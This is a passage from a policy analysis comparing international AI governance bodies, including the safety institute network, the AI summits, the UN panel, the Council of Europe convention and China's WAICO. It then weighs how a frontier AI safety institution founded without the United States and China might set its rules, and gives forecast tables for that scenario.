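|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Methods for testing frontier models | Founder | Absent |
| AI summits | 2023 | Political declarations, at first on frontier safety | Signed in 2023 and 2024, refused in 2025 | Signed in 2023 and 2025, not in 2024 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Created 2025 | Evidence and discussion | Opposed the panel | Supports a leading UN role |
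| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature 2024 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed, not ratified | Absent |
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | Advice on responsible use of AI | Founder | Absent |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Signed 2026 | Access to AI, training and common standards | Absent | Founder and host |

### Bodies concerned with frontier safety

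Several governments set up institutes from 2023 onwards to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. In November 2024 the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not invited to be a founder, and in 2025 it presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

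The network's members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but they cannot order a company to change a model or delay its release. There is no treaty to join, so a new country needs the agreement of the existing members. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, so the network's founders, not an outsider, changed how it describes its work.

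The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, the United States, nine other countries and the European Union adopted the leaders' declaration, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

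India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Britain had called the first one a safety summit, but France's "action" summit and India's "impact" summit gave more attention to jobs, growth and access. Each host decides whom to invite, and the declarations are not binding, so a government can miss one summit and sign at the next without formally joining anything.

In September 2026 Finland and Norway called on states to consider an international body that could set standards for AI and make it possible to check whether others were keeping their agreements. Neither the United States nor China signed the call at its launch. The proposed body would deal more with frontier safety than most existing ones do, but so far it has no members or rules.

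### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarize the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Neither body can make binding rules, and neither covers military uses of AI.

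The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was 117 to 2, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The previous September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

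The United States could not stop the panel because it has no veto in the General Assembly. American scientists can serve on the panel as individuals, without their government's support. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and the Global Dialogue held its first session the same month. Every UN member may attend the Dialogue, so a state that stays away from one session can attend the next without negotiating its entry.

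Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, argues that the UN's AI initiatives so far cannot produce binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He sees this as an opening for organizations designed by a single state, such as the one China hosts.

### A human rights treaty that China would need permission to join

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty exempts activities that protect national security and does not limit the abilities of frontier models. The preamble mentions extending cooperation to other states that share the treaty's values.

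The United States helped draft the Council of Europe's AI convention although it is not a member of the Council. American negotiators wanted to limit the treaty's effect on private companies. The final text lets each party either apply the convention's duties to companies directly or address the risks from companies by other measures. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden but, as in the seabed and Kyoto cases, has not ratified.

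The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The European Union may also ratify, and the European Commission proposed in June 2025 that it do so (the text is in the Council of the European Union's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). In August 2026 Magliveras wrote that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified.

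China did not take part in drafting the convention, so it faces a stricter entry rule than the states that did. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe may invite China to accede only if every existing party consents. Every party must also accept an amendment before it takes effect. If the United States ratified early, it could veto both China's accession and any amendment.

The Global Partnership on AI is also selective, though it makes no binding rules. A group of mostly rich democracies founded it in 2020 to promote responsible AI, and an OECD plan (2024) merged it with the OECD's own AI work. Its 44 members include the United States and India but not China. Applicants must accept the OECD's principles on AI, which cover human rights and democratic values as well as safety.

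### The organization signed in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan were among them, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil. The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

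Eight more states signed within about two weeks. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 states by region: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list does not include the United States, Japan, India or any European Union member.

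WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its stated purposes include addressing AI's risks together and promoting safe and trustworthy systems, but most of its functions concern access. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, and encourage joint research and open-source software. It is also supposed to align national strategies, rules and technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional body for communications authorities, lists common standards and compatibility between systems among its main functions. None of these functions gives WAICO the power to inspect a frontier model or stop its release.

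The agreement sets up a Council, where every member state is represented, and a Secretariat to carry out its decisions. Two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to decide anything. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, and a single vote with three. The actual numbers are slightly higher if every member that attends also votes:

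| Number of members | Attendance required | Fewest votes that can pass a decision | Votes required if all attend | Votes that can block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |

With 29 members, for example, at least 20 must attend, and if only 20 do, a decision needs 14 votes (two-thirds of 20, rounded up). In a three-member organization, a single vote could decide only if two states attended, one of them abstained, and the Council did not count abstentions as votes.

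Any state may apply to join, and the agreement lists no conditions, but the Council has to approve the application. China has no special vote or veto in that decision. If the ordinary voting rule applies and all 37 signatories become members, China would need the support of twelve others to keep the United States out. According to SESEC, the Council can also make a non-member an observer. This would let a hesitant government attend without taking on a member's duties.

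Formal equality may matter less than who pays and who supplies the technology. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes. With the Council's approval, WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. A country with large AI companies could therefore contribute far more than its assessed share. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capacity, and asks whether the organization will be genuinely pluralist or will in practice spread China-led standards.

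The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so absent powers cannot delay it as they did Kyoto. But Magliveras warns that an organization with three members would defeat its own purpose if the other signatories were slow to ratify. On 10 November 2026, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the agreement. Two more ratifications were still needed, so WAICO's founding was not yet complete.

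### Fifteen AI instruments compared

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of these bodies in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They wrote it in June, a month before the signing, so they had to rely on China's stated plans. They classified fifteen treaties, declarations, strategies and organizations by who could join, their main priorities and how much formal structure they had.

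For each instrument, the researchers gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 to its emphasis on each of several principles. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. The result can range from −2, for an instrument concerned entirely with rights and safety, to +3. A separate score counts five formal features: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Their results for the bodies discussed here, along with the European Union's AI Act, are:

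| Instrument | Who can join | Orientation | Emphasis on development (0–2) | Formal features (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0 | 3 |
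| Council of Europe convention | States that share its values | −1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that no working organization combined open membership, no values test and a focus on development. Only China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a declaration, combined all three. None of the eight Western-led instruments got the top score for development, while six of the other seven did. The researchers think WAICO is better described as a place where developing countries agree on positions to take to other forums than as a case of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a rival body.

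This conclusion depends on the researchers' own coding judgments, and they did not test whether other people would give the same scores. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is a reason to want independent coding of a Chinese government project. The index is also a poor guide to how seriously a body takes frontier safety, because it treats safety as the opposite of development. An instrument that strongly emphasized all five principles would score only +1, and the UN's zero could mean that it emphasizes both sides or neither.

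The signing has made WAICO's score for formal features out of date. WAICO got only one point because in June it had little more than a name, a host city and a purpose. The signed agreement provides for all five features, but they will exist only on paper until the agreement takes effect and the Council adopts a budget.

The study predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political condition for entry and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. These predictions have held up well so far. Of the 37 states on SESEC's list, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Partnership. But a few governments have joined bodies on both sides. Kenya helped found both the network of safety institutes and WAICO, and Georgia signed both the Council of Europe convention and the Shanghai agreement.

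### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China's official position is that global AI rules should be made mainly at the UN and should respect each state's sovereignty. WAICO's agreement accordingly commits it to work towards convergence with the UN's efforts. Magliveras argues that if WAICO produced rules, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its discussions. China could then use WAICO to influence the UN, which the United States distrusts, and the United States would have no say as a WAICO member because it has not joined.

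The American government has been more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

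If these talks allow the United States and China to settle the most urgent dangers between themselves, each would have less need for a body that other states founded. The talks could also increase that need, because any shared standards would require someone to check compliance, and neither power is likely to accept the other as the only inspector. Too little has been put in writing to tell which effect is more likely.

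### Which rules are firm enough to last?

Founding rules can lock in only if they place real duties on members and are hard for them to change. The summits, the Global Dialogue and the network of safety institutes do not meet this standard, because their members can change course without breaking a treaty, as the United States did in Paris. But if companies and regulators came to use the institutes' testing methods routinely, a latecomer might have to accept them even though no rule required it.

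The Council of Europe convention would be hard to change once it took effect, since each party can veto amendments. But its duties are general and leave governments a lot of freedom in how to carry them out. Its entry rule may be stricter than its rules on AI. Little in the text would force a state such as China to redesign a frontier model, but it could not join without every party's consent.

WAICO's voting rule makes ordinary decisions easier to adopt and replace than strict consensus would. A member can also leave on one year's notice, but must still pay what it owes. Magliveras thinks the organization could adopt binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, but it has not adopted any. Lock-in is more likely to come from technology than from these rules. If members train their officials on the same systems and build public services around common standards, switching later will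 be expensive, much as it was for the internet's protocols. This would matter a good deal for trade and access, but much less for control of dangerous models.

The firmest rules for frontier models are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The United States and China cannot join the Act because it is a regional law, but it applies to foreign companies that offer their models there. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. It can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

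The AI Act gives the European Union a form of go-it-alone power, because American and Chinese companies have to follow it to sell there, although neither country had a vote on it. Changing the main duties requires a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments. The computing threshold is easier to change, because the European Commission can adjust it unless the Parliament or those governments object.

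## What should founders of a frontier AI safety institution expect from absent powers?

In the earlier cases, outsiders usually changed the rules when the members badly needed their participation and could easily reopen the rules. A frontier AI safety institution that starts without the United States and China will badly need both, but its founders can still decide how easy its rules are to reopen.

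### Who has the models, the chips and the leverage?

American companies make the strongest public models, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power on its own can match either country.

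Computing power is at least as lopsided. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. These shares are rough, because the data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity and companies have built a great deal since. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips.

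Other countries have more leverage over the production of those chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most leading AI chips, two South Korean firms make most of the specialized memory, and Japanese firms supply essential equipment and chemicals.

This leverage is hard to use. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington has a say over their export. China has never been able to buy ASML's best machines, so it has less to lose from a further ban. Taiwan could not easily join an organization of states, because Beijing would object.

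Talent is more widely spread. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 42 per cent of leading AI researchers worked in the United States, 28 per cent in China and roughly 30 per cent elsewhere. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Governments can hire these researchers to test models but cannot stop them from moving to California.

Control over access to their customers is probably other countries' strongest leverage, as the European Union's AI Act shows. But the United States can also withhold its models from those customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. The reported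 reason for the order was a security weakness, but a government could use the same power to seek concessions.

### A body with 25 members

The Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026 suggests which governments might found a safety body without the United States or China. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for a body that can bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questioned whether global rules for frontier AI could work without the United States and China. Although that title refers to 21 countries, the published list of supporters contains leaders or ministers from 20, plus the president of the European Commission.

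On 9 November, nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Four of them (Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone) had not signed the September text, so 24 countries signed at least one of the two. If South Korea, which makes memory chips, also signed, the total would be 25.

Suppose these 25 states found a safety body in 2027, although none has promised to. Members agree to keep a frontier model off their markets unless it passes shared tests, and to make developers report serious incidents. Each state has one vote on the council, which can change the tests by a two-thirds majority. If everyone votes, 17 votes pass a change and nine block it. Nine of the 25 states belong to the European Union, so together they could block any change.

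**The United States seeks entry.** Suppose an American government asks to join in 2029. It would have one vote in 26 on rules that mainly affect American companies, and it would probably want more influence. It might ask for a permanent seat on an inner committee, a way to block changes to the tests, and protection for military projects and trade secrets. The members would have good reason to agree, since American entry would bring most of the world's frontier models under the tests.

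If the council could grant these terms by its own decision, the talks might take a year or two. If every member had to ratify the terms, a single parliament could delay them. The US Senate might then refuse consent anyway, as it did with the Permanent Court. Members could avoid the Senate by keeping American duties light enough for a president to accept alone, but the next president could then withdraw just as easily.

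China would raise some of the same demands, and would probably resist foreign inspectors even more. If both powers joined, the body would have 27 members, and blocking a decision would take ten votes. The nine European Union members would lose their joint veto, so they might want something in return for admitting both.

**The United States seeks an exemption.** It could ask the members to accept American tests in place of their own, much as it obtained an exemption from the minimum tax by arguing that its own taxes were good enough. It could threaten tariffs or restrict access to new models. The council could agree within months, and the American president would not need Senate approval. This is the most likely of the three outcomes because the United States would get most of what it wanted while giving up very little.

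The effect on safety would depend on how strict the American tests were. According to the Future of Life Institute, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review before certain models are released. If members accepted a voluntary review as equivalent to their compulsory tests, their rules would cover few frontier models. China would probably then ask for the same treatment, and members would have to explain why they trusted American tests but not Chinese ones.

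**An absent power backs a rival body.** China could use the World AI Cooperation Organization, once it takes effect, and the United States could gather its own group or settle matters with China directly. A state can belong to two bodies if they do different work. Kenya signed both the September call and the Shanghai agreement. Conflict would begin if a rival approved a model the safety body had rejected. Members that rely on imported models would face the most pressure to use it anyway, and the founders could lose them even if they never formally withdrew.

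### Found now, or wait?

One practical reason to found the institution now is that a body that already has staff, tests and a way to report incidents could expand quickly once the large powers became interested. Their interest could come suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Historically, members have found new rules easier to change than old ones, so founders who leave room for changes early can still make a deal with the absent powers later.

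But the founders might spend years regulating countries that do not make the most dangerous models, and might give the public the impression that someone has the problem under control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks even the November declaration, which three large American companies backed, lacks enforcement power.

One argument for waiting for both the United States and China is that they develop the leading models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but says it needs both countries to take part. A rule that binds neither could slow cautious developers without slowing the leading ones.

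Waiting gives each power a veto over whether anything starts. Both have signed texts that commit them to little. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* lists them among the 86 countries behind a statement from the New Delhi summit that contained no binding commitments. A narrower treaty might make more progress. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with rules that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

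### A core of two, or a coalition without them?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks, until it is safe. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could add other states with significant power or leverage, but the researchers want changes to require the consent of only a few parties, so that the agreement stays flexible.

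The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would have physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's leading H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Members would also restrict research that makes models more capable.

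The best argument for this plan is that it begins with the two governments that could stop frontier development. They would not have to trust each other, because each could check the other's chips. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar case for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose to build up to it in stages. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives little reason to expect it soon. The plan also shifts the problem of absence to other states. Britain, France and India would have no guaranteed part in writing the rules, and the draft directs export controls, sanctions and possibly stronger measures mainly at states outside the agreement. Go-it-alone power on this scale would probably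 bring many states in, but they might have little loyalty to rules they accepted under pressure.

A coalition of middle powers would try to avoid that position. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Mark Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. His AI minister has discussed a safety organization with other governments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help bring such countries together.

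Brookings argues that middle powers can collectively preserve some choice between American and Chinese technology. Together they could offer a company a large market or deny it access, and they include the countries that make essential chip equipment. But each country can be tempted or threatened individually. For example, the United States could offer early access to its models to any government that left the coalition, and the governments most worried about cyberattacks might find that hard to refuse.

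Members of a wider coalition would also want different things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Turkey called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported pacing frontier development but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Countries with little AI may see a strict testing regime as one more obstacle to getting it.

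The choice between these plans depends on what the institution is supposed to do. Shared tests and incident reports are like the landmine treaty, because they are useful even if only 25 states adopt them. A limit on training is more like the sugar cartel, because one large developer outside it could defeat its purpose. The founders can therefore reasonably start on shared tests and incident reports now, but should not expect a limit on training to achieve much until both powers accept it.

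### Designing rules that outsiders can join

Founders can reserve a seat for an absent power to show that they want it to join and to limit what it can later demand. An AI treaty could follow the seabed model by reserving seats for the two states with the most AI computing power. If states were ranked by their computing power on a fixed date, the promise would be dependable, but a declining power could keep a privilege. Updating the ranking would avoid this but let members argue about the figures every year. The bigger risk is that the power never joins. The United States has been unable to use its seat on the seabed council since its provisional membership ended in 1998, so an institution should be able to meet and vote while its reserved seats are empty.

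The threshold for entry into force can give absent states a veto. If founders copied the 55 per cent figure from Kyoto and Paris and applied it to the world's AI computing power, the treaty could not start without the United States, because all other countries together have about 25 per cent on Epoch AI's estimate. Even a 20 per cent threshold would require either the United States or China, because the rest have about 10 per cent. Requiring a set number of states instead avoids this problem, but if the number is too low, the body may start with a few members that have little AI between them.

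Provisional application would let the founders begin testing as soon as they signed and give a hesitant power a trial period. But a state that gets most of the benefits this way has less reason to ratify, and some parliaments would object to rules they had not approved. Limiting provisional application to two or three years would help with both problems, though a time limit did not persuade the US Senate in the seabed case.

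Founders could penalize powers that stay out by barring untested foreign models or withholding chip-making equipment. Trade limits helped bring China into the ozone treaty, but that treaty's members accounted for nearly all of the chemicals they restricted, while the 25 states in the scenario have perhaps a tenth of the computing power. Barring foreign models might also deprive members' own hospitals and cyber defenders of the best tools. A ban would work better if it applied to any developer that refused the tests, whatever its nationality, and if members could get a good model elsewhere.

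The founders also have to decide which rules should be hard to change. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new amendment. An AI treaty could similarly let its council revise tests and technical thresholds by vote, while requiring ratification for changes to members' basic rights and duties. But the council could also use that power to weaken the tests and thresholds quickly under pressure. Requiring a larger majority to loosen a test than to tighten it would reduce that risk.

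A scheduled review gives an absent power an opening, because members have to make decisions then anyway and outsiders have often won changes at such moments. It also gives that power a reason to wait instead of joining now. Technical rules probably need a review at least once a year. The founders could first review the voting rules and reserved seats after three years, when they would know whether the absent powers were seriously interested in joining.

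### Where the past is a poor guide

AI changes much faster than treaties do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The talks that rewrote the seabed rules lasted four years. If negotiators took that long to agree on a limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run, a run at the limit could by then produce a model that would have needed 81 times the limit (3⁴) when talks began.

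That pace may also be increasing. In a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British prime minister quotes a letter from his government's AI Security Institute, which wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". A concession that took twelve years to obtain, as the United States' did in the seabed case, would come far too late to matter here. Members and outsiders would both have to bargain more over how to update the rules than over the rules themselves.

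Unlike armies or colonial mandates, frontier AI is held by private companies, which can accept rules that their governments have not. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the United States did not. Developers that signed it promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog.

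Founders could therefore get some of what they need without the American government. But Google, Meta and every Chinese developer were not on the Paris list. The order to Anthropic in June also showed that a government can override a company's arrangements with foreigners overnight. If American law barred a company from sharing test results abroad, its signature in Paris would be of little use to the founders.

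Compliance is harder to check than in most of the earlier cases. Satellites can show a mine or a large data centre, but not what a data centre is computing. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the chips, because devices that report a chip's use are not ready. If the United States and China stayed out, the founders could inspect only their own small share of the world's chips. They could test a model that a company wanted to sell them, but not one it kept for its own use.

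A state whose AI gave it a lasting military or economic advantage might also have no reason to bargain. Like the power in the earlier numerical example whose outside option was better than any deal, it would stay out even if founders reserved a seat for it. Past outsiders were seldom so independent. For example, the United States wanted legal certainty for its seabed miners, and India wanted uranium.

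The two powers may, however, have reasons to settle. If neither expects to stay ahead for long, each has a reason to reach an agreement before the other catches up. They would also have a reason if they came to believe that a system out of human control would threaten its owner too, because a lead would not protect them from it. The historical cases cannot show which belief will prevail, because no earlier regime dealt with a technology that its owners thought might escape their control.

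### Making a forecast that can be wrong

A useful forecast needs a question that someone can later answer. For the 25-member body, the question could be whether, within five years of the rules taking effect, the members will change a rule or grant an exemption after the United States or China has publicly demanded it. This question doesn't cover damage to the institution or changes the members wanted anyway.

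The closest comparisons for a frontier AI safety institution are seabed mining, ozone, Kyoto and the minimum tax. In each case, a few large states accounted for much of the activity, and the members badly needed those states. The outsider got its change in three of the four. Britain's budget dispute is a poor comparison because Britain was already a member, and so are the internet's protocols, because their users could manage without any particular government.

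The last column below shows the underlying success rates that would be reasonably consistent with each record, using a standard 95 per cent interval.

| Past cases | Outsider got its change | Plausible underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seventeen episodes | 7 of 17 | 18–67% |
| Members badly needed the outsider | 5 of 7 | 29–96% |
| The four closest cases | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| Rules were hard to reopen | 0 of 9 | 0–34% |

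Closer comparisons have fewer cases and therefore wider ranges. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent and randomly chosen, and they are neither. The cases also leave out one that may be especially relevant, that of France and China, which stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 and then joined without changing it. But the treaty had recognized both as nuclear-armed states from the start, so they already had the status they would have asked for.

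A reasonable starting estimate for the scenario is 35 to 80 per cent if the council can change the tests by vote, and roughly 5 to 35 per cent if all members must ratify every change. Both estimates assume that the founders adopt binding rules, which is far from certain.

Five events should move the first estimate:

| Date | What to check | How it should move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| G20 summit in Manchester, 2027 | Do the United States and China both endorse the compact that Britain is proposing? | Down if they do, since they would have accepted similar rules in advance |
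| Opening of the UN General Assembly, September 2027 | Have the governments behind the September 2026 call published a draft treaty, and who can amend it? | Up if a council can change the rules by vote, sharply down if every member must ratify |
| 9 November 2027, a year after the Paris Declaration | Does the promised public repository contain test results for leading American models? | Down if it does, since members could get information from companies without their government |
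| 31 December 2027 | Have the United States and China published a written agreement on AI with some means of checking it? | Up if they have, since other states would be under pressure to match it |
| 31 December 2027 | Has the World AI Cooperation Organization taken effect and adopted standards for testing models? | Up if it has, since China would have a working rival to point to |

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the core principle of Britain's plan, that people must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed Manchester Compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) links the plan to the Manchester summit. If both powers endorse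 only the principle, the estimate should hardly change, because they have signed general statements before. If they also accept the reporting and independent checks, that would be much stronger evidence.
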